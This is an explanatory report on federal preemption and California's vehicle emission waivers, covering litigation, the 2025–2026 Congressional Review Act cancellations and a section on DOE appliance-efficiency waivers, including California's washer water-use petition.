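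NHTSA concluded in 2019 that federal law preempted any state limit on carbon dioxide from cars and that such limits had been void from the start. It concluded the same about zero-emission quotas, because selling more electric cars raises the average fuel economy of a manufacturer's fleet. States could still regulate greenhouse gases that had "no bearing on fuel economy", such as refrigerant leaking from air conditioners. EPA then treated NHTSA's conclusion as a reason to withdraw the waiver.

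By 2022 much of this no longer applied. NHTSA had repealed its conclusions in December 2021, saying it had no authority to issue a regulation on how far the 1975 law preempted state rules. EPA added that it should never have considered that law. Section 209(b) lists the grounds for refusing a waiver, and conflict with another statute is not among them.

EPA was probably right about its own role, but that does little to protect California's rules. Section 209(b) lets EPA "waive application of this section", meaning the Clean Air Act's ban on state emission standards, and does not mention any other statute. A judge could hold that EPA correctly granted the waiver but that the 1975 law still blocks the rule.

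California can also answer the preemption argument. Many smog controls affect how much fuel a car burns, so a very broad reading of "related to" would endanger rules that Congress plainly wanted the state to have. Congress also widened California's authority in 1977, which would be odd if the fuel-economy law had taken much of it away only two years earlier. The answer is weaker for carbon dioxide limits, which are much more closely tied to fuel economy than smog limits are, and which Congress was not thinking about in the 1970s.

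The argument continues. The Miami Herald reported that the Transportation Department sued CARB in March 2026 over its zero-emission and tailpipe greenhouse-gas rules, claiming they are illegal.

### Taking a waiver back

Section 209 sets out when EPA should grant or refuse a waiver, but it neither provides a procedure for withdrawing one nor forbids withdrawal. To withdraw the waiver in 2019, EPA had to rely on the idea that an agency has inherent power to reconsider its own decisions.

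That idea is reasonable up to a point. If EPA granted a waiver because of a mistaken test result, it would be strange if nobody could correct the error. A waiver for cars built twelve years later also depends on forecasts, some of which will be wrong. Congress ordered EPA to refuse a waiver when one of the statutory grounds for denial applies, so there is a case for letting EPA withdraw a waiver when it discovers that such a ground applied all along.

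In 2022 EPA accepted that it could reconsider a waiver, but only in very narrow circumstances. It could do so to fix a clerical or factual error, or if facts relevant to the waiver criteria had changed so much that the original grant was in doubt. It also had to act within a reasonable time and take account of those who had relied on the waiver. EPA found that the 2019 withdrawal failed these tests because it came more than six and a half years after the grant and rested mainly on a new interpretation of the statute.

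The reliance argument is the most persuasive part. Carmakers have to design engines and order parts years before a model goes on sale. If they expect the next administration to cancel a waiver, a company that invests early in cleaner cars risks losing money to a rival that waited. EPA called the waiver a "stable market signal" on which the whole arrangement depends. Other states rely on it too, because each state that copies California's rules has to pass its own regulations and give manufacturers two years' notice.

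EPA's own record counts against this view, because in 2009 it reversed the earlier refusal largely by changing its interpretation of the statute. Reversing a refusal disrupts fewer plans than withdrawing a waiver, since a refusal gives businesses no permission to rely on, and that is a good reason to treat the two differently. But this distinction comes from EPA's reasoning about reliance, not from section 209, and an Administrator who disagreed could publish different reasoning. Only a court ruling or an amendment to the Act would make the limits on withdrawal hard to remove.

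### The carmakers divide

The events of 2019 gave mixed evidence of how much companies rely on a waiver. In July, two months before the withdrawal, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen announced a deal with California to cut greenhouse-gas emissions from their new cars nationwide by about 3.7 percent a year for the 2022 to 2026 models. This was looser than the limits EPA had set under Obama but much tighter than the 1.5 percent a year that the Trump administration settled on in 2020. Volvo joined them, and the five companies signed binding agreements with CARB in August 2020.

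In October 2019 other companies, including General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler, asked to join the litigation over the withdrawal on the federal government's side. They said they wanted a single national standard. General Motors dropped out in November 2020, a few weeks after Joe Biden won the presidential election, and Toyota and Fiat Chrysler followed early in 2021.

The companies that signed apparently preferred predictable rules to the loosest rules available. EPA could not undo the agreements by withdrawing California's waiver, because a contract with the state does not depend on one. California obtained emission cuts in states that had never adopted its standards. But the agreements bound only the companies that chose to sign, and those were likely to be the ones that found the terms easiest to meet.

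An industry that has invested under a waiver will not necessarily defend it. These manufacturers had all faced the same California standards since 2013, and they still split. Product plans and guesses about the next election seem to have mattered at least as much as money already spent. In June 2022, Ford and others asked to join the next lawsuit in support of the restored waiver, but Toyota and General Motors were among the companies that lobbied Congress against later California standards in 2025.

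### Ohio v. EPA and the claim of equal sovereignty

That lawsuit began in May 2022, when several groups of fuel producers and seventeen states led by Ohio challenged EPA's decision to restore the waiver. The fuel producers argued that California's rules did not meet the waiver criteria, and the states argued that the 1975 fuel-economy law preempted the rules. A ruling on either claim would have settled a question on which EPA had reversed itself between 2019 and 2022.

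The D.C. Circuit's *Ohio v. EPA*, decided on 9 April 2024, answered neither. To have standing to sue in federal court, a party must have suffered an injury that the defendant caused and that a court order would probably remedy. The judges held that the challengers had not shown that a remedy was likely. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Ohio v. EPA*, they saw no basis to conclude that carmakers "would, in fact, change course with respect to the relevant model years" if the waiver disappeared. By April 2024, most of the model years in the waiver had passed, and manufacturers had largely settled their plans for the remaining one. A waiver that covers a fixed set of model years can therefore come close to expiring before a court examines it.

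The states did have standing for a constitutional claim. They argued that the Constitution guarantees the states equal sovereignty and that Congress had violated this guarantee by giving California a power it denied the other forty-nine. The Supreme Court had relied on a similar principle in *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), when it struck down the formula that decided which states needed federal approval before changing their election rules. If the principle applied to the Clean Air Act, the waiver provision would be at risk of being struck down whatever EPA thought of a particular rule, because Congress had written it for one state.

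The D.C. Circuit rejected the claim, holding that equal sovereignty does not limit laws that Congress passes under its power to regulate interstate commerce, such as the Clean Air Act. Ohio and its allies asked the Supreme Court to take the case, but the justices declined to hear the constitutional question, so the D.C. Circuit's ruling on it stands. Their refusal does not mean they agree with that ruling, and they could still take up the question in another case. A statute that let any state apply for a waiver would largely avoid the equal-sovereignty objection.

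### Diamond Alternative Energy and who may sue

The Supreme Court agreed to decide whether the fuel producers had standing. The case is named after Diamond Alternative Energy, a subsidiary of the oil refiner Valero. Before the argument, the new Trump administration asked the Court to pause the case because EPA's acting head wanted to reassess the 2022 decision. The justices refused, and on 20 June 2025 they ruled 7–2 that the producers had standing.

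Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, found it "straightforward" that California's rules injured companies that sell gasoline, since the rules were meant to make cars use less of it. The dispute was over whether a ruling would remedy that injury. California and EPA under Biden had argued that carmakers would not build more gasoline cars even without the rules, so fuel producers would gain no extra sales. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Diamond Alternative Energy, LLC v. EPA*, the Court applied "commonsense economic principles" and found that removing the rules would probably lead to at least some additional fuel sales. The challengers therefore did not have to produce further evidence of what each manufacturer would do.

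Two justices dissented. Justice Sotomayor would have sent the case back to the D.C. Circuit because she thought it had wrongly believed that all the California rules expired with the 2025 models. The zero-emission quota did end then, but the greenhouse-gas limits continue, as FreightWaves' *SCOTUS decision on California Clean Cars waiver could have benefit to trucking* explains. Justice Jackson objected to taking the case at all, writing that the dispute was "largely moot already" and that the administration would probably withdraw the waiver soon. She warned that the ruling would help the fuel industry in future attacks on the Clean Air Act and would strengthen a perception that "moneyed interests" get an easier hearing than ordinary people.

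The decision did not settle whether the waiver was valid, but it makes any waiver easier to challenge. California's rules do not regulate oil refiners, yet the refiners could sue because the rules reduced demand for their product. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) highlights the Court's statement that judges may draw "predictable, commonsense inferences" about how regulated companies will respond. A state that persuades every carmaker to accept its standards, as California tried to do with its 2019 agreements, may still face suppliers with good reason to fight them, especially if the standards greatly reduce demand for what those suppliers sell.

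### Since the ruling

The case returned to the D.C. Circuit, where little has happened. Inside EPA's *Court Eyes Next Steps In Fight Over EPA’s 2022 California Emissions Waiver* (2025) reported that on 29 September the court asked the parties to propose next steps. On 5 December 2025, about twenty years after California first applied for a greenhouse-gas waiver, EPA asked the court to put the case on hold. The Climate Litigation Database lists that motion as the case's current status.

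In June 2026 EPA instead sent four California waivers to Congress so that lawmakers could cancel them under the Congressional Review Act, as they had cancelled three others in 2025. E&E News' *EPA sends more California waivers to the GOP buzzsaw* identified three of the four as the 2009 grant, the 2013 grant and the 2022 restoration. Holt Edwards, a lawyer at Bracewell, said this "likely puts the EPA on a more solid legal footing" than trying to withdraw the waivers itself (republished in Bracewell 2026). Congress can undoubtedly change the law, but EPA's power to withdraw a waiver is disputed.

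California sued on 22 June, arguing that a waiver is not the kind of decision that Congress can cancel in this way (California Attorney General, 2026). On 2 September Judge Beryl Howell of the federal district court in Washington ruled that California was probably right. She ordered EPA to withdraw or correct its reclassification of the waivers as rules, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Federal court blocks Trump EPA's attack on state clean vehicle standards* (2026). *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling* (Shepardson, 2026) reported that senior Republican senators appealed to a higher court on 4 November to overturn her decision. By then the Senate had not held the vote that observers expected in September, and under its own procedures it had effectively run out of time to do so.

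## Congress cancels three California waivers in 2025

On 12 June 2025 President Trump signed three resolutions cancelling waivers for California's most demanding vehicle rules, one for cars and two for trucks. Congress passed them under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which it had never before applied to a waiver. It did not amend section 209(b), and it did not have to find that California had failed any of the waiver criteria. EPA used the same method in June 2026, when it sent four waivers to Congress.

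### What the three waivers allowed

Advanced Clean Cars II extended the earlier rule's zero-emission quota for cars. Zero-emission vehicles had to make up 35 percent of a manufacturer's new cars and light trucks in the 2026 model year, 68 percent in 2030 and 100 percent in 2035. Plug-in hybrids could count for up to a fifth of the quota. The rule also tightened pollution limits for new gasoline cars. Californians could keep their gasoline cars and buy used ones.

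Advanced Clean Trucks set similar quotas for truck makers, starting with 2024 models. By 2035, electric or other zero-emission models had to make up 55 percent of sales of the largest pickups and vans, 75 percent for heavier delivery and work trucks, and 40 percent for the tractors that pull long trailers.

The heavy-duty engine rule, which CARB calls the Omnibus regulation, cut the limit on oxides of nitrogen from new truck engines by 75 percent for 2024 models and 90 percent for 2027 models. It also lengthened warranties and made the tests more like real driving. It did not require anyone to sell electric trucks, and its purpose, reducing smog, was close to what Congress had in mind in 1967.

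California asked for the car waiver in May 2023. EPA granted it about nineteen months later, in December 2024, and California held it for less than six months. Columbia Law School's *EPA Grants California's Clean Air Act Preemption Waiver Request* gives the date of the official notice as 6 January 2025. By then manufacturers were close to building the first models that the quota covered, and the president who would appoint the next EPA Administrator had already been elected.

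### The Congressional Review Act, step by step

The Act gives Congress a quick way to cancel a federal agency's rule.

1. The agency sends its new rule to both houses of Congress and to GAO. The rule may not take effect until it does.

2. A member of Congress introduces a resolution of disapproval. The Act fixes its wording, which names the rule and declares that it "shall have no force or effect". Members have roughly sixty days, counted from the day Congress receives the rule or the day the agency publishes it, whichever is later. If a rule arrives near the end of a session, the next session gets a fresh period.

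3. Both houses vote. In the Senate, thirty members can force a resolution out of committee, debate lasts at most ten hours, and nobody can offer amendments. Opponents therefore cannot use a filibuster, the delaying tactic that takes 60 of the 100 senators to overcome. A simple majority is enough.

4. The president signs or vetoes the resolution. Once he signs, the law treats the rule as if it had never taken effect.

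5. The agency may not issue the rule again in "substantially the same" form unless Congress later passes a law specifically allowing it.

A president rarely signs a resolution against his own administration's rules, so Congress mostly uses the Act just after a new president takes office, against rules from the previous president's last months. The truck-quota waiver was nearly two years old, which would normally have made it too old to cancel under the Act. But EPA had never sent any of the three waivers to Congress, because it did not consider them rules, so the sixty days had never begun. EPA's new leadership sent them in February 2025, and in June 2026 it used the same reasoning to send one from 2009. If waivers count as rules, Congress can still cancel any that EPA never submitted, however old they are.

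### Is a waiver a rule?

The Congressional Review Act takes its definition of "rule" from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. That law separates rules, which set policy for the future (such as an exhaust limit for all new trucks), from orders, which settle a particular case (such as a permit for one mine). Congress can use the fast procedure only against rules, and the Congressional Review Act excludes those of "particular applicability".

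In 2023, GAO concluded that Congress could not use the Act against EPA's 2022 restoration of California's greenhouse-gas waiver. GAO found that the restoration was an order and that, even if it were a rule, it would be one of particular applicability. On 6 March 2025, GAO told members of Congress in *Observations Regarding the Environmental Protection Agency’s Submission of Notices of Decision* (2025) that the same analysis would apply to the three new submissions. Larson (2025) reported in *Federal legislators attempt to repeal California Clean Air Act waivers* that the Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official who advises senators on Senate procedure, also concluded that the Act did not cover the waivers.

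State of California's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in the later suit over the four waivers, argues that a waiver is an order, not a rule, because it exempts California from the Clean Air Act's ban on state standards. The Administrative Procedure Act defines a license to include a "statutory exemption" and classes the granting of a license as an order. The complaint also quotes notices from 2004 to 2010, including the 2008 refusal, in which EPA stated under presidents of both parties that a waiver decision "is not a rule".

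The lawyers Michael Buschbacher and Jimmy Conde argued on Notice & Comment, a Yale law blog, that the Congressional Review Act does apply to EPA waivers. They said the dispute depends on whether a waiver has "general applicability," and after GAO's letter they addressed that question in *More Thoughts on Why the Congressional Review Act Applies to EPA “Waivers”*. A waiver's practical effects support their view. Although it names one state, every manufacturer that sells cars in California has to meet the state's standards once EPA grants it, and other states can copy them, so it looks much more like a national policy than a permit for one mine.

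The White House budget office (OMB) cited a precedent in its *CA Waiver Letter to GAO* (2025). It said EPA had once sent Congress a decision revoking a Clean Air Act preemption provision, and that GAO's website still listed the decision as a final rule. This is probably the 2019 withdrawal, which EPA published jointly with an NHTSA regulation, so it is a weak precedent for a waiver issued on its own.

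California has the better argument on the definitions. Many orders affect people they do not name. A gas pipeline permit, for example, is an order even though it affects landowners and fuel prices in several states. Legal Planet (2025) warned that if Republicans ignored the Act's limits, Democrats could later cancel pipeline approvals in the same way. Congress could also cancel a waiver under an AI statute if an agency could call the waiver a rule years after granting it.

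### How the Senate got around the problem

Supporters of the resolutions also argued that, regardless of the definitions, the decision was not GAO's to make. American Energy Alliance's *Congress, Not the GAO, Gets to Decide on the California Waiver* (2025) claimed that GAO has no role under the Act. That is an overstatement, because agencies must send GAO their rules and GAO reports on the major ones. But the Act does not give GAO a veto over which resolutions Congress may consider. Senator Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia, who chairs the environment committee, told Axios (2025) that, in her opinion, anything an agency submits to Congress as a rule is a rule.

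The House voted first, on 30 April and 1 May. It passed the resolution against Advanced Clean Cars II by 246 votes to 164, with 35 Democrats in favor, and the two truck resolutions by narrower margins. Under the parliamentarian's advice, Senate Democrats could have demanded 60 votes, which Republicans did not have.

John Thune, the Republican majority leader, avoided a direct vote to overrule her. On 21 May, during debate on an unrelated resolution about hydrogen vehicles, he asked senators to decide the procedural question. The Republican majority voted that a resolution could use the fast procedure if the agency had submitted its action as a rule. Thune presented this as a refusal to let GAO limit the Senate's powers. Democrats replied that he had abolished the filibuster for any action an agency chose to relabel as a rule. The Democrats' description of the vote's effect is more accurate,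 though the Senate can interpret its own rules and the parliamentarian only advises.

The next day the Senate voted 51 to 44 to cancel the car waiver. Elissa Slotkin of Michigan was the only Democrat in favor. The truck resolutions also passed, and Trump signed all three on 12 June.

If the label decides, as in Capito's test, an administration can choose which of its predecessor's decisions Congress may cancel quickly. The issue came up at an August hearing on California's challenge to the 2026 submissions, where Judge Howell remarked that "Agencies could willy-nilly decide what's the final rule" (Guillén, 2026, *Judge mulls California challenge to Trump's air waiver rollback*). She also doubted at that point whether she could hear the case at all.

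### Why supporters wanted the waivers gone

The main policy argument against the waivers was that they affected drivers well beyond California, because so many states follow its standards. American Energy Alliance's *Congress, Not the GAO, Gets to Decide on the California Waiver* called the result a de facto national mandate for electric vehicles, and added that federal agencies had relied on California's programme to justify their own rules. Texas, whose voters have no say in who runs the California Air Resources Board, later argued similarly in court that other states in practice have to go along with California even when they disagree, according to Law360's *State of California et al v. United States of America et al*.

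The rule's feasibility was also an issue. In 2024 plug-in vehicles were roughly a quarter of new car sales in California but only about a tenth nationally. Several states that had copied the rule were much closer to the national figure but faced the same 35 percent quota for 2026. A carmaker that fell short could buy credits from a competitor such as Tesla, sell fewer gasoline cars or pay penalties.

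Trump's objection was partly constitutional. *Federal Judge Grapples With California Emissions Standards Repealed by Congress* (Vadum, 2026) quotes his statement on signing, in which he denied that the Constitution gives one state "special status" to limit consumers' choices nationwide. The D.C. Circuit had rejected the equal-sovereignty version of that claim a year earlier. But Congress did not need a constitutional violation to act. It created the waiver, and an elected majority may decide that an outgoing administration used it to end the sale of gasoline cars, a purpose Congress never contemplated in the 1967 compromise.

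These arguments are strongest against the car quota and hardly apply to the engine rule, which left truck makers free to sell diesels. The industry objected to the engine rule because of the price of compliant engines and doubts about whether there would be enough of them.

Critics answered that California's air pollution justified the rules. According to Larson's report, ten million Californians lived in areas with severe ozone pollution, and state officials said that zero-emission vehicles were critical to the plan to clean it up. Critics also objected that Congress had revoked the waivers without testing them against the criteria for granting them. Republicans had introduced ordinary bills to rewrite those criteria. The Congressional Research Service lists one that would have forbidden waivers for rules limiting the sale of combustion-engine vehicles and another that would have repealed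 the waiver power altogether. Either bill would have needed 60 votes in the Senate.

### What "substantially the same" could rule out

After Congress cancels a waiver, the Congressional Review Act's bar on a "substantially the same" rule might prevent a later Administrator from granting another. The Act does not define the phrase, and no court has settled how much a new rule has to differ from the old one.

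The Securities and Exchange Commission faced this restriction after Congress cancelled in 2017 its rule on oil and mining companies' payments to foreign governments. An earlier statute still required the commission to issue such a rule. In 2020 it adopted a new one that required less detailed disclosure, and explained at length why it was not substantially the same. An agency can therefore regulate the same subject again, but it may have to adopt a weaker rule.

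A waiver is harder to compare than a disclosure rule because it does little more than let California enforce a particular regulation. On a narrow reading, EPA is barred only from approving the same three sets of standards again. A middle reading would also bar a waiver for any zero-emission quota that ends at 100 percent, but might allow one for a quota that ends at, say, 70 percent. The broadest reading would bar any later waiver for tailpipe standards as too similar. Trump's signing statement leaned toward a broad view, ruling out future waivers that would impose California's policy goals on the whole country. *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules* (Shepardson, 2026) similarly describes the stakes of the 2026 attempt as the indefinite loss of California's power to regulate tailpipe emissions.

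The broadest reading of the resolutions is hard to reconcile with the Clean Air Act. Section 209(b) still provides that the Administrator "shall" grant a waiver unless one of the three findings applies. Congress did not repeal that sentence, and a judge would probably hesitate to find that three resolutions, each naming a single decision, had made it meaningless. Still, a future EPA would have to defend any new waiver against this objection, and carmakers would have to plan without knowing whether the defense would succeed. The question may be resolved, because on the day the resolutions became law, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered CARB to start work on a successor to the car rule.

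### The states' lawsuit

California and ten other states sued in federal court in northern California on the day of the signing. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States*, each of the other ten had adopted at least one of the three regulations. The states claim that EPA had no authority to reclassify the waivers, that the resolutions violate the Congressional Review Act, and that Congress and the president violated the separation of powers and the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give the federal government. They want the court to declare the resolutions unlawful and undo EPA's submissions to Congress.

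The states' claims face two obstacles. One is a clause in the Congressional Review Act that bars judicial review of any "determination, finding, action, or omission" under the Act. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. Bernhardt* (2019), a case about hunting in Alaskan wildlife refuges, the federal appeals court for the western states held that this clause blocks claims based on statutes but not constitutional claims. Law360 reported that Judge Haywood Gilliam said that ruling posed a "significant challenge" to some of the states' claims.

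The other obstacle is that a resolution signed by the president is a law. At the hearing on 19 February 2026, the Justice Department's lawyer argued that Congress could plainly have passed a statute preempting California's rules, so it made no sense to call its disapproval of the waivers a flagrant constitutional violation. Vadum reports that Gilliam saw "some irregularity" in the process but told California that no court had ever struck down legislation on the state's Tenth Amendment theory. California's lawyer replied that the federal action was itself unprecedented.

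The government's point about Congress's power is strong. Republicans lacked 60 senators in 2025, but the 60-vote requirement comes from the Senate's own rules, which judges are very reluctant to enforce. The states' best answer is that Congress chose a procedure with fixed limits, and that a resolution exceeding those limits cannot have the special effects the Act provides, including the bar on later waivers. A court might accept that the three waivers were cancelled but refuse to apply the bar.

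The case has moved slowly. In December 2025 Gilliam refused to let Texas and several trade groups join as defendants. The appeals court partly reversed that decision in July 2026. It held that three groups representing carmakers and dealers had a right to join, and that Gilliam should reconsider the requests of six others. In late October the Climate Litigation Database listed no ruling on the government's motion to dismiss, and on 4 November Shepardson described the case as pending. Gilliam has said he expects the appeals court to make the final decision.

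California did better in Washington, where it sued before Congress had voted on the four waivers EPA submitted in 2026, so Judge Howell could order EPA to correct its paperwork without setting aside an Act of Congress. Her ruling is preliminary and the administration has appealed, but it suggests that a state's best chance is to sue as soon as an agency relabels a waiver.

Relabeling the waivers as rules may matter even if Congress never votes. An agency must normally give the holder of a federal license notice and a chance to correct any fault before taking the license away. California's complaint argues that the relabeling would also remove that protection, making it easier for EPA to withdraw the waivers itself.

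### Air-quality plans, states and manufacturers

The truck-quota decision had also covered some smaller rules, on subjects such as airport shuttles and warranties, so the three resolutions removed federal permission for six California regulations. All six were part of the state's plan for meeting national air-quality standards. The California Air Resources Board's *Federal actions impede California’s clean air efforts and endanger public health* warns that a state that misses those standards can face stricter permitting for factories and lose federal highway money. The board's chair, Lauren Sanchez, called this a "deliberate catch-22", because the federal government sets the standards and has taken away some of the means of meeting them.

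CARB expected its 2022 strategy as a whole to cut oxides of nitrogen by 200 tons a day in 2037, but it does not say how much of that cut depended on the six rules. EPA also imposes sanctions only after it finds a failure and gives the state time to correct it. Still, vehicles cause much of California's smog, so the state cannot easily replace any lost cuts by regulating something else.

In September 2025 CARB adopted emergency rules confirming that manufacturers could certify vehicles to its previous generation of standards, for which it still had waivers. Those waivers include one that EPA granted in 2013 and sent to Congress in June 2026. If Congress cancelled that waiver too, CARB would lose this fallback.

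Some follow-on states had begun to retreat before Congress acted. Maryland's governor delayed penalties under the car quota in April 2025, and Vermont's paused enforcement of the car and truck quotas in May, both because the targets looked out of reach. Vermont nevertheless joined California's lawsuit, perhaps to keep the power to set such quotas.

The truck makers' response tested California's other source of leverage, contracts. In 2023 the largest manufacturers had promised CARB that they would meet its truck standards whatever happened in court, in return for CARB relaxing some of its requirements. Two months after the resolutions, Daimler, Volvo, Paccar and International sued to escape the agreement, with the Justice Department's support. In October 2025 a federal judge temporarily barred CARB from enforcing it. The 2019 agreements with five carmakers had seemed to show that a contract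 could outlast a waiver, but the ruling on trucks suggests this is much less certain when the contract commits companies to standards that federal law once again preempts.

### The end of federal greenhouse-gas limits

On 12 February 2026 EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. That finding was the legal basis for federal greenhouse-gas limits on vehicles, so the repeal also removed those limits. Vadum reports that environmental groups and others sued within a week.

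The repeal could help or hurt future waiver requests. With no federal limit on carbon dioxide, California can easily show that its own is at least as protective. But the third ground for refusing a waiver is inconsistency with section 202(a), the provision under which EPA sets vehicle standards. An Administrator who believes that section 202(a) does not cover greenhouse gases could argue that a state limit on them is inconsistent with it. EPA has traditionally confined the consistency requirement to lead time and test procedures, so this argument would stretch it considerably.

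Some states may go further and argue that if the Clean Air Act does not cover greenhouse gases from cars, it does not preempt state limits on them either, so no waiver is needed. That argument would be difficult to make because Section 209(a) broadly bans any state standard "relating to the control of emissions" from new vehicles. Even if it succeeded, the 1975 fuel-economy law would still be an obstacle.

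### Ships, harbor craft and a bill to add more vetoes

In July 2026, while California's challenge to the first four submissions was before Howell, EPA sent Congress two more decisions (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Preliminary Injunction in Lawsuit Challenging Trump Administration’s Attack*, 2026). They authorized rules for ships in port and for harbor craft such as tugboats and ferries. On 11 September, Howell declared that submission improper too. The House still planned to vote (Shepardson, *Trump administration appeals ruling blocking EPA from sending California auto emissions rules*, 2026), and within a week it had passed both resolutions.

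The Senate followed on 3 December. Ship & Bunker's *US Senate Votes to Roll Back California's Shore Power Rules for Ships* (2026) gives the votes as 51 to 46 on the ship resolution and 50 to 39 on the harbor craft resolution. Both went to Trump for his signature. Two Republicans, Bill Cassidy of Louisiana and John Curtis of Utah, opposed the ship resolution, according to Incumbent's *H.J. Res. 210* (2026).

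The ship rule requires vessels at berth to plug into electric power or capture their exhaust. Republicans argued that it raises costs for consumers and that the capture technology is not ready. Stone (2026), in *Senate votes to revoke California rule that cuts pollution from ships*, reports that the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach have put more than $400 million into shore power, and that the head of the Los Angeles port expects ships to go on using it. Equipment already in place can preserve some of a rule's benefits after the waiver is canceled, but shipping companies can choose not to plug in when diesel is cheaper.

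Representative James Gallagher, a California Republican, introduced the Protect America from CARB Act, H.R. 10154, in August 2026. It would require California to get approval for its waivers from the departments of Agriculture, Energy, Interior and Transportation as well as EPA. Any one of five officials could then block a waiver, and four of them would run departments that don't mainly deal with air pollution. Gallagher says the state's rules make life too expensive for families in his district, according to Politico's *Republican bill would limit California pollution waivers* (2026). Unlike the resolutions, the bill would need 60 votes in the Senate, and it will lapse if it isn't law by the time this Congress ends in early January 2027.

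## Appliance efficiency: a waiver any state may seek but few can win

The Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975, whose fuel-economy clause complicates California's car rules, also covers household appliances. Under the act, the Department of Energy sets minimum efficiency standards for products such as furnaces and clothes washers, and no state may set stricter ones.

The ceiling also covers things the federal rule does not regulate. Ross (2017) explains in *Appliance & Equipment Efficiency Standards* that a federal energy standard for a product also blocks state limits on its water use. In 2001 the department set energy standards for home clothes washers but decided that it had no authority to limit their water use. From then on, states could not limit it either.

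Any state may ask the Department of Energy for a waiver. By 2012, two states had asked under the test Congress wrote in 1987, and the department had refused both.

### What the state has to prove

The waiver used to be easy to get. The original law required a "significant State or local interest" and a standard stricter than the federal one, and it barred only state rules that would unduly burden interstate commerce. The department began granting waivers routinely. In 1987 Congress rewrote the test to keep the market uniform, and the Senate's report on the bill said that "achieving the waiver is difficult".

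*Effect on other law*, section 6297 of title 42 of the U.S. Code, sets out the current test in subsection (d). The state must show by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely true than not, that its rule is needed to meet "unusual and compelling State or local energy or water interests". Vehicle law instead places the burden of proof on those who object to California's waiver, so thin evidence helps California there but would defeat a state seeking an appliance waiver.

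"Unusual" means that the state's interests differ substantially, in nature or magnitude, from those of the United States generally. To show that they are also "compelling", the state must show that its rule is preferable or necessary compared with other ways of saving or supplying energy or water, given the costs, benefits, burdens and reliability of each. Those alternatives include waiting for the market to produce better machines. The department makes the comparison in light of the state's own energy or water plan.

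Even if a state proves all this, the Secretary of Energy must refuse the waiver if opponents prove that the rule would significantly burden the manufacture, marketing, distribution, sale or servicing of the product nationwide. The Secretary has to consider added costs, harm to smaller companies, the work of redesigning products, and whether the rule would encourage a "proliferation" of state requirements. Other states have no right to adopt a rule because one state has received a waiver for it, so each must file its own petition. The likelihood that other states will want the same rule also counts against the first state that petitions.

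The Secretary must also refuse a waiver if opponents prove that the state's rule would probably make a type of product, or a feature people can now buy, unavailable in the state. The Senate report gave frost-free refrigerators as an example. If only some classes of product would become unavailable, the Secretary can still grant a waiver for the rest.

The Secretary has six months from filing to decide and can extend that to a year, but the statute has no provision for a missed deadline. If the Secretary grants the waiver, the state rule cannot apply to products manufactured in the next three years, or five if companies need longer to retool. A successful state could therefore wait four years or more for its rule to take effect, long enough to include a presidential election.

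The statute is clearer about withdrawal than section 209 of the Clean Air Act. If the department later amends the federal standard, a company subject to the state rule can ask the department to withdraw the waiver, but the company must prove that the amendment justifies withdrawal. The statute also calls the waiver a "rule", so an administration that wanted Congress to cancel one under the Congressional Review Act could treat it as a rule more easily than EPA could treat its waivers as rules. A state could still argue that a rule for one state has only "particular applicability" and so falls outside that act.

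### California's washing machines

In 2002, California's legislature ordered limits on how much water washers could use. Washers used about 22 percent of the water in a typical home, and the state was short of water. The legislature knew that federal law preempted such limits, so it also told the California Energy Commission, which writes the state's appliance rules, to seek a waiver.

The commission based its limits on a "water factor", the gallons a machine uses per load divided by the capacity of its tub in cubic feet. A five-cubic-foot washer that uses 50 gallons has a water factor of 10. The rule set a maximum of 8.5 from January 2007 and 6.0 from January 2010 for both top-loading and front-loading machines.

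The California Energy Commission estimated in its *Petition to Exempt from Preemption California's Water Conservation Standards* (2005) that the 6.0 limit would save 4.76 billion gallons in its first year. Once Californians had replaced every washer, the saving would reach 66.7 billion gallons a year (about 204,000 acre-feet), roughly what the city of San Diego used. A buyer would pay about $130 more for a washer and save about $243 on water and energy over its 14-year life.

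The larger figure is the saving per machine multiplied by 900,000 sales a year for 14 years, so it assumes that without the rule, washers sold in the last year would have used as much water as those sold in the first. But the commission had some evidence that voluntary measures were slow. After a decade of rebates and publicity, machines with the federal Energy Star label for energy efficiency made up only 39 percent of the California market at the end of 2003.

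The petition reached the department on 16 September 2005. In November the department objected that the petition lacked a required statement about whether any state agency was considering the same issue. The department accepted the corrected petition on 23 December and signed its refusal on 20 December 2006, just under a year later and fifteen months after the petition first arrived.

### The refusal in 2006

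The Department of Energy's *Energy Efficiency Program for Consumer Products* (2006) gives three independent reasons for the refusal. The first was that the 8.5 limit was due to start within days, while the law required a three-year wait. The department said that California had analyzed only its own dates and had not supplied the information needed to approve later ones.

The second reason was that California had not proved "unusual and compelling" interests. It met half of the definition, because the department accepted that its water needs were unusual in magnitude. California withdrew more than six times as much water as the average state, its population was growing faster than most, and its water cost more. Manufacturers had objected that other western states had similar problems, but the department compared California with the national average instead of with its neighbors. A problem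 can therefore still qualify if a whole region shares it, as long as the whole country does not.

California failed on the comparison with alternatives. The department said the commission had not explained how it estimated the extra cost of an efficient washer, which the commission had called perhaps the most important driver of its economic analysis. For alternatives other than rebates, the commission had relied on national estimates from a 2000 federal study, but the department wanted to know what those alternatives would achieve in California.

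The third reason was that top-loading washers would disappear. No top-loader on sale met the 6.0 limit; the best had a water factor of about 6.3. Maytag, a manufacturer, said that traditional top-loaders made up at least 60 percent of California's washer sales. The Association of Home Appliance Manufacturers (2006) had told the department that the petition failed every part of the statutory test.

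The manufacturers' association modeled the rule's effect and predicted that the industry would lose between $100 million and $641 million, or 16 to 103 percent of its total value. The department found that the association had not justified the model's inputs. For example, the new production capacity that companies would need appeared to exceed California's expected demand. The opponents therefore failed to prove a significant national burden, but this did not change the outcome, because failing on any one point was enough to defeat the state's request.

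### The Ninth Circuit's decision

California asked the department to reconsider, got no answer within 30 days, and went to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Judge William Canby's opinion in *California Energy Commission v. DOE* (2009) rejected all three reasons as arbitrary and capricious.

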